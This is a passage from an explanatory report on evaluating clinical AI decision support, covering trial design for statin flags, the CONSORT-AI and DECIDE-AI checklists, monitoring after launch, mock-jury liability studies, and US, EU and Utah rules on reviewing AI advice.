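The cholesterol row assumes that a statin lowers LDL by 40 mg/dL in the extra 7.2% of patients, and that the standard deviation between people is 35 mg/dL. The kidney row is for a 20% reduction in the kidney trial's main outcome. Detecting that reduction takes so few people because the outcome is common and occurs within two weeks.

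### When a chain of smaller studies is enough

Researchers would never get an answer about a statin prompt if they had to run a trial that measured heart attacks directly. Smaller studies can replace that trial if earlier trials have shown that statins work in similar patients, and if the flag's only important effect is to change who gets them. Researchers then need to measure how many patients are prescribed statins, whether they keep taking them, and how many people are treated who should not be. A few thousand participants would be enough to measure all three, or perhaps 10,000 with clustering.

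The weak point of this approach is that it assumes the extra patients benefit as much as the average patient in the drug trials. Patients who start a statin only because of a prompt may be older, less convinced or at lower risk. In the text-message trial, the prompts had the least effect on those at highest risk. If the five-year risk is 5% in the whole group but 4% in the patients whose treatment changes, the prompt prevents a fifth fewer events than the simple multiplication implies. Researchers should therefore use the risk of the patients whose treatment changed.

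A trial must measure patient outcomes directly when nobody has shown that the usual response to the flag works. Kidney alerts are the clearest case. Direct measurement is also necessary when a flag could lead to many different responses, as the label in the STORM trial could, or when a tool gives feedback on every decision in a visit, as Penda's did. No set of drug trials covers everything a clinician might do after such a message, including harmful actions. A direct trial is often feasible in hospitals, where bad outcomes are common and soon apparent, though showing a small reduction in deaths would still take tens of thousands of patients.

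Trials that measure direct medical outcomes are scarce, even for software that follows an established guideline. In *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Aksu, Gashi and colleagues searched for randomised trials that measured these outcomes and described how the software used the guideline. Their first search, in August 2022, found 6,203 records, and 18 papers qualified.

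### What researchers have to report about the clinicians

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, one of two checklists for trials of AI decision support. DECIDE-AI is for the first small studies in live care, after a silent test. It treats clinicians as study participants, like patients. Researchers should report how they recruited and trained the clinicians, who the clinicians were, how much they used the system, how often they agreed with it, and why they departed from its advice. Researchers should also report software and user errors, how easy the system was to use, and how clinicians' performance changed with practice. The checklist omits trust because there is no accepted way to measure it.

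CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state who the intended users are, what expertise they need, how the software's output contributed to decisions, and where actual decision-making differed from the plan. They should also analyse the software's errors or explain why they did not.

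Neither checklist has separate items for how often reviewers accept correct and incorrect advice, so a trial can comply fully without showing how well review worked. The checklists set a minimum for reporting and don't measure a study's quality. They can also apply to simple software. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System*, a November 2026 study of a warfarin dosing tool, used DECIDE-AI for a rule-based system, and a statin flag is much the same kind of software.

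CONSORT changed in 2025. In *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, Moher, Boutron and colleagues describe a new section on open science and more emphasis on harms. CONSORT-AI still extends the 2010 version. As of August 2026, the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* listed no revision of CONSORT-AI, but did list a planned guideline on stating exactly which effect a cluster-randomised trial estimates.

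Language models have added to the need for an update. In *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, Huo, Collins and colleagues list new checklists for studies of chatbots and language models, but advise researchers running randomised trials to keep using CONSORT as well. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked 74 trial reports against CONSORT-AI, counting an item as fully reported only if the report answered every question under it. Only 23% fully reported the software version, 36% the analysis of errors, and 34% how people handled the system's inputs and what expertise they needed. Ko and colleagues also point out that CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a language model. Changing those instructions can change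 the advice while the version number stays the same.

### What to monitor after adoption

A trial tests one version of the software, with clinicians who know that researchers are watching. Liu and colleagues say a plan for surveillance after launch is vital, because even small software changes can affect safety. Yet only three of the 106 trials that Chen, Wilson and colleagues reviewed reported ongoing checks of the software's performance. Their review also cites a diabetes tool that clinicians largely stopped using within a year after incentives for its use ended.

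Every week, the hospital can track how many patients lack each input, how many have each diagnosis according to the software and according to the record, and how many flags each clinician receives and overrides. It should break these figures down by site, patient group and software version. If a figure changes suddenly, the hospital knows where to look but still has to find the cause.

Every few months, blinded judges can examine a new sample of accepted flags, overridden flags and unflagged patients. This is the only routine check of whether reviewers are still separating right flags from wrong ones. Calibration takes longer to check, and for statins the analysis has to account for patients who have started treatment.

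A hospital can also hide a small random share of its flags. If it raises 3,000 statin flags a year and hides 5% of them, it has 150 patients for comparison. That would give it about a 90% chance each year of detecting the original 7.2-point effect, so if the difference disappeared, the prompt would probably have stopped working. Patients whose flags were hidden would lose little if the flags became visible the following year. It would be hard to defend hiding flags that have been shown to save lives within days, such as the Taiwanese ECG warning, so for those the hospital would have to rely on the other checks.

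Before launch, the hospital should decide which results would lead it to switch the flag off and who can give the order. Doctors saw warnings of possible errors in the QRISK2 calculator months before the regulator had it switched off.

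## Who answers for a reviewed decision: mock juries, surveys and rules

When a patient is harmed after a clinician has reviewed a flag, a court may have to decide whether the clinician was negligent, meaning that the care fell below what a reasonably careful clinician would have provided. Courts have decided few such cases involving AI, so researchers have described invented lawsuits to members of the public and asked how they would rule. Most of these invented cases involve radiologists, who use AI more than other doctors do.

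### Rejecting a flag before a mock jury

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues wrote two cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either flagged the abnormality or found nothing, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

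*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had rejected the flag, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Just over 56% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case when no AI was involved. Participants were also more lenient toward the radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality too.

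The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the rejected flag added about 17 percentage points to the share who blamed her for the missed bleed. Some extra blame is reasonable because a flag is a reason to look again, but how much depends on how often the flags are wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 of 1,000 scans and only ten of those show a bleed. A radiologist who rejects a flag from this system is usually right, but a juror who hears only about the case she got wrong may think she ignored a reliable warning.

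Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the error rate. A hospital that audits its flags would therefore have useful evidence for a doctor's defence, as well as a check on the software.

### Reading the scan twice

The team's second study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order of work affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, in which 282 people read about the missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, she looked before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. She found no bleed in either version. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke, which made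 the bleeding worse.

Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. If the two groups were equal in size, the confidence interval for that 22-point difference runs from about 11 to 33 points. The 53% is close to the 56% who sided with the patient in the first study when there was no AI, though the participants and the question were different.

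The experiment can't show why the second reading helped. The radiologist who read twice put in more effort and also formed an opinion before the AI could influence it, and participants may have favored her for either reason. A version in which she read the scan twice after seeing the flag would separate the two explanations.

Reading twice also takes longer, and the order of work that best protects a doctor in court may not be best for her patients. Bernstein and colleagues expect reading twice to reduce automation bias and presumably make diagnoses more accurate, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, but their study measured only blame. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's advice did no better than those who saw it first, and did worse on the final diagnosis and next steps.

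### Advice that departs from standard care

Rejecting advice can also mean departing from the treatment most doctors would give. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) separated these two choices in an experiment with 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The study included doctors because German courts appoint medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether care was negligent.

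Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

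| AI recommended | Doctor | Patient received | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Non-standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | Non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | Standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI. Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not, a difference of 0.42 points. The difference was the same for the non-standard dose. Doctors who gave the non-standard dose scored 0.29 points lower than those who gave the standard one, whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice. Americans therefore penalised disagreement with the AI slightly more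 than a departure from standard care. The German public penalised departures from standard care more, with an average penalty of about 0.3 points, compared with about 0.2 for disagreeing with the AI.

All three groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected a standard recommendation. A doctor who overrides a statin flag is usually doing the same, because the software follows the guideline. But even the lowest ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so on average participants leaned towards finding the decision reasonable.

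Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from using AI. Their results also suggest that the same fear could make doctors reluctant to overrule the AI.

### From blame to needless tests

Grayson Baird, who worked on the *Nature Health* study, thinks radiologists already have this incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who doubts a flag can protect herself by ordering another scan. The patient then goes through the anxiety and discomfort of the scan, and somebody else usually pays for it.

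A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a radiologist orders another scan whenever the expected legal cost of missing a bleed outweighs the trouble of ordering it, and that without AI her threshold is a 1% chance of a bleed. If rejecting a flag raises her chance of losing a lawsuit from 56% to 73%, the expected legal cost rises by about 30% and her threshold falls to 0.77%, a fairly small change. But a flag may also make a lawsuit more likely, because some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. If patients were also twice as likely to sue, her threshold would fall to 0.38%.

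Doctors have the same worry about risk scores. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview study, doctors were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from the AI's. One asked what would happen if a tool flagged a patient as suicidal and the doctor disagreed after talking to him.

Legal pressure is probably weaker for statins, because an untreated patient would have to show that going without the drug caused his heart attack. If statins prevent a quarter of heart attacks, there is only about a one in four chance that a statin would have prevented his. Civil courts in the US and England generally require a cause to be more likely than not, although some American states allow claims for a lost chance of a better outcome. A patient who develops diabetes after taking a statin he didn't need would have similar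 trouble proving that the drug caused it. He may also never learn that the flag was wrong, whereas a patient who has a heart attack has an obvious reason to ask why nobody treated him. The legal pressure that does exist therefore favours accepting statin flags.

### How real lawsuits differ

The invented cases leave out causation. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the cause of the harm was undisputed and that they had only to judge the doctor's conduct. In a real case, the two sides may argue mostly about what caused the harm.

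Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other before they vote. An expert for the doctor could explain that most of the AI's flags are wrong, which would have some of the same effect as stating the error rate. Individual answers to an online questionnaire can't show how 12 people would resolve a disagreement. If 73% of individuals side with the patient, a jury that must be unanimous might find for the patient much more or much less than 73% of the time.

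Most malpractice claims settle before trial and out of public view. The mock-jury results could still affect these claims, because lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do. Penn State notes that hospitals could use the findings when deciding whether to settle.

Bernstein and colleagues' radiology cases also test only one kind of mistake, rejecting a correct flag. They don't include a radiologist who accepts a wrong flag and sends a healthy patient for surgery. If jurors punished that mistake just as severely, the incentive to accept flags would be smaller. In the chemotherapy experiment, patients were also harmed when the AI's advice was accepted, and participants were more forgiving of acceptance than of rejection when the AI had recommended standard care. When it had recommended a non-standard dose, acceptance and rejection got similar ratings, though for the German doctors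 the confidence interval (−0.12 to 0.67) doesn't rule out a noticeable preference for accepting.

### Why the blame falls on the reviewer

Surveys cited in *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026) found that the public mostly holds doctors responsible when AI-assisted care goes wrong, while doctors more often blame developers and institutions. Radiologists were split in a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, with 41% expecting the radiologist to be legally responsible and 41% favouring shared responsibility with the manufacturer.

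Legal responsibility also usually falls first on the doctor. Most legal experts consider the professional responsible for the final decision if AI only assists, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026). The same paper warns that doctors could also become liable for ignoring AI once its use is standard. A 2018 notice from Japan's health ministry defined AI as a tool and left final responsibility for the diagnosis with the doctor. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (2026) questions whether that description is still adequate now that AI has more influence on decisions.

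Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University and two co-authors argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that this arrangement is unfair, because people assume that the human operator controls the technology and so blame her for failures she could not have prevented. As Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) summarises their argument, doctors have to avoid both relying on wrong advice and dismissing right advice, often without knowing how the software reached its answer. They want hospitals to give doctors checklists for evaluating AI advice, track the outcomes, and let doctors practise with AI in simulations. In Britain, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues had similarly warned in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (2024) that clinicians could bear the liability for errors they have little control over.

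A reviewer's sign-off can also protect the developer from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This case covers only one contract in one state, and Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are increasingly holding AI companies responsible. But where such a clause works, the developer benefits from having a reviewer even if the reviewer cannot realistically catch the software's mistakes.

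### Should the law protect reviewers?

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' performance and limitations. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product.

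The proposal followed an AMA brief on liability in October, in which the AMA argued that doctors shouldn't have to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of its development and use is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA also criticised indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer pay a vendor's legal costs (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

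The argument is convincing for mistakes like the QRISK2 fault, which a doctor had little chance of noticing but TPP could have found by testing. Making the developer pay for such errors gives the party best able to prevent them a reason to do so.

The argument for protecting doctors from liability is less convincing for mistakes the reviewer could have caught. If a screen shows that the patient smokes and the doctor knows he doesn't, she can catch the error most easily and is perhaps the only person who can. Protecting her from the consequences of approving it without checking would weaken one of her reasons to check. The patient could also have trouble getting compensation if the law protected the doctor and a licence agreement protected the developer, which is presumably why the AMA wants the insurance requirement as well.

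Much would depend on what "as intended" means. Developers of decision support intend clinicians to review its advice, so a doctor who accepted a flag without reading it arguably did not use the product as intended. Lawyers would then argue about how well the doctor reviewed the flag, much as they do now.

The protection could also increase the pressure to accept flags. A doctor who accepts a wrong flag could argue that the AI product injured the patient, but a doctor who overrides a correct flag probably could not, since the product gave good advice. If the law protected only doctors who accept wrong flags, overriding would become legally riskier for doctors relative to accepting. A law could avoid this by also protecting doctors who record a sensible reason for an override.

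Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, while AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk.

### A trial that changed who was responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu tested whether telling doctors who is responsible changes how well they diagnose. They randomly assigned 105 licensed doctors in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing exam. For each case, the doctor gave an initial diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could revise the diagnosis if the advice differed.

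Three groups first read a statement about how responsibility was divided between doctors and AI developers, and later saw a matching prompt before the final diagnosis. The first group had full responsibility, and the second shared it equally with the developers. The third had what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, with reminders when the doctor and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement.

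| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) |

Doctors with dynamic responsibility got about one more case right out of ten than the control group. Doctors who shared responsibility equally got about one fewer right, though that could be due to chance. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

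The equal-responsibility result somewhat supports the case against shielding doctors, because people who share the blame may take less care. But the full-responsibility result suggests that stricter liability wouldn't help either. One likely reason is that doctors in the control group already assumed they were responsible, so the statement added nothing new.

The dynamic group's improvement may have had little to do with blame, because a prompt to look again at a disagreement could help even if it didn't mention responsibility. Testing this would take another group that saw a neutral prompt at the same point. When the doctor and the AI agreed, the system went straight to the next case, so none of these arrangements could catch a mistake both had made. Each group was also small, and the doctors were answering exam questions, so they couldn't be sued for their mistakes. A change in the law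 might have a larger effect because the consequences would be real, or a smaller one because doctors rarely think about the law while treating a patient.

### The American rule: can the clinician check the basis?

Under US law, some decision support software doesn't count as a medical device, so the FDA doesn't regulate it as one. To be excluded, the software must meet several conditions. It can't analyse medical images, so the tools in the radiology cases are devices. It must also let clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

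In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA explains how it interprets this test. It recommends that developers describe the inputs, missing values and validation results. It also treats urgent decisions as a poor fit for the exemption, because the clinician may not have time for an independent review. A statin flag that lists the patient's blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking status and links to the guideline would have a good chance of passing.

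The test is whether the clinician could review the basis for a recommendation. A developer doesn't have to show that clinicians who had this information used it, or that they rejected more wrong recommendations than right ones. A developer that passes is also exempt from the FDA's device requirements, so the possibility of review takes the place of other evidence about the product.

Two earlier cases show that being able to review the basis of a risk estimate does not guarantee that a doctor will notice an error. Doctors could inspect every box on the QRISK2 form, yet the fault may have lasted for seven years. The old American risk score was a published equation, but a doctor could have reviewed it carefully without noticing that its estimates were too high.

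Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard in *Automation complacency*. They argue that software is making the decision, whatever the vendor calls it, if nobody could assess all the factors behind its recommendation in a reasonable clinical time. The research model with about 645 inputs would clearly fail this standard, and a statin score with a dozen inputs should pass. But the standard considers only whether a clinician could check the inputs, and a doctor with time to check a dozen may not check any.

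### The European rule: awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

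The EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. EU device law requires this assessment for most software that informs treatment decisions. The Act does not count systems as AI if they only carry out rules written by people, such as showing a message when potassium is low. It is less clear how the Act applies to a fixed statistical equation such as QRISK3.

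These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028.

The European rule is more demanding than the American exemption because it covers the reviewer's training and authority as well as the information on the screen. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had been trained to evaluate AI output critically and errors planted in that output still lowered their scores.

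Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many wrong recommendations a reviewer should catch. Other provisions of the Act require developers to manage risks and test their systems, so an assessor could ask for an experiment that gives reviewers deliberately wrong advice. A developer could instead try to comply by providing a warning about automation bias, a training module and an override button. Whether the rule requires effective review will depend largely on which approach assessors accept.

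### Utah: less review as the numbers grow

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of review.

| Patients | Doctor's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
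| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) presents a scale of AI autonomy that separates AI that needs a person to authorise each action from AI that doesn't. The stages cross that line. In the first stage, a person authorises each action before it happens. From the 101st patient, the AI acts without that authorisation, so the doctor can correct a bad prescription but can't prevent it. The risk is limited because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and a wrong acne cream is much easier to correct than a missed cancer treatment.

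Unlike the American exemption and Article 14, this arrangement records a doctor's judgement on each of the first 500 patients. The record could provide evidence, but if the doctor rejects none of the first 100 prescriptions, the true share she would reject could still be as high as 3%. If she rejects none of the first 500, the upper limit falls to 0.6%.

Those limits also assume that she notices every bad prescription. If she catches only half of them, as participants did with wrong recommendations in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, finding no errors in 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. An approval rate of 100% could therefore mean that the AI is excellent or that the doctor has stopped checking its prescriptions.

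The weekly checks have the same weakness. Suppose a software update makes 5% of prescriptions wrong and the doctor checks 20 each week. A doctor who catches every wrong prescription they check has a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first week, but a doctor who catches only half of them has a 40% chance.

Utah could test the reviewer as well as the AI. During the first stage, the company could add some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the doctor's queue, block them from reaching patients, and count how many she rejects. Another doctor could prescribe for some of the same patients without seeing the AI's choice. The state could then base each reduction in review on the error rates of both the reviewer and the AI, rather than on the number of patients alone.
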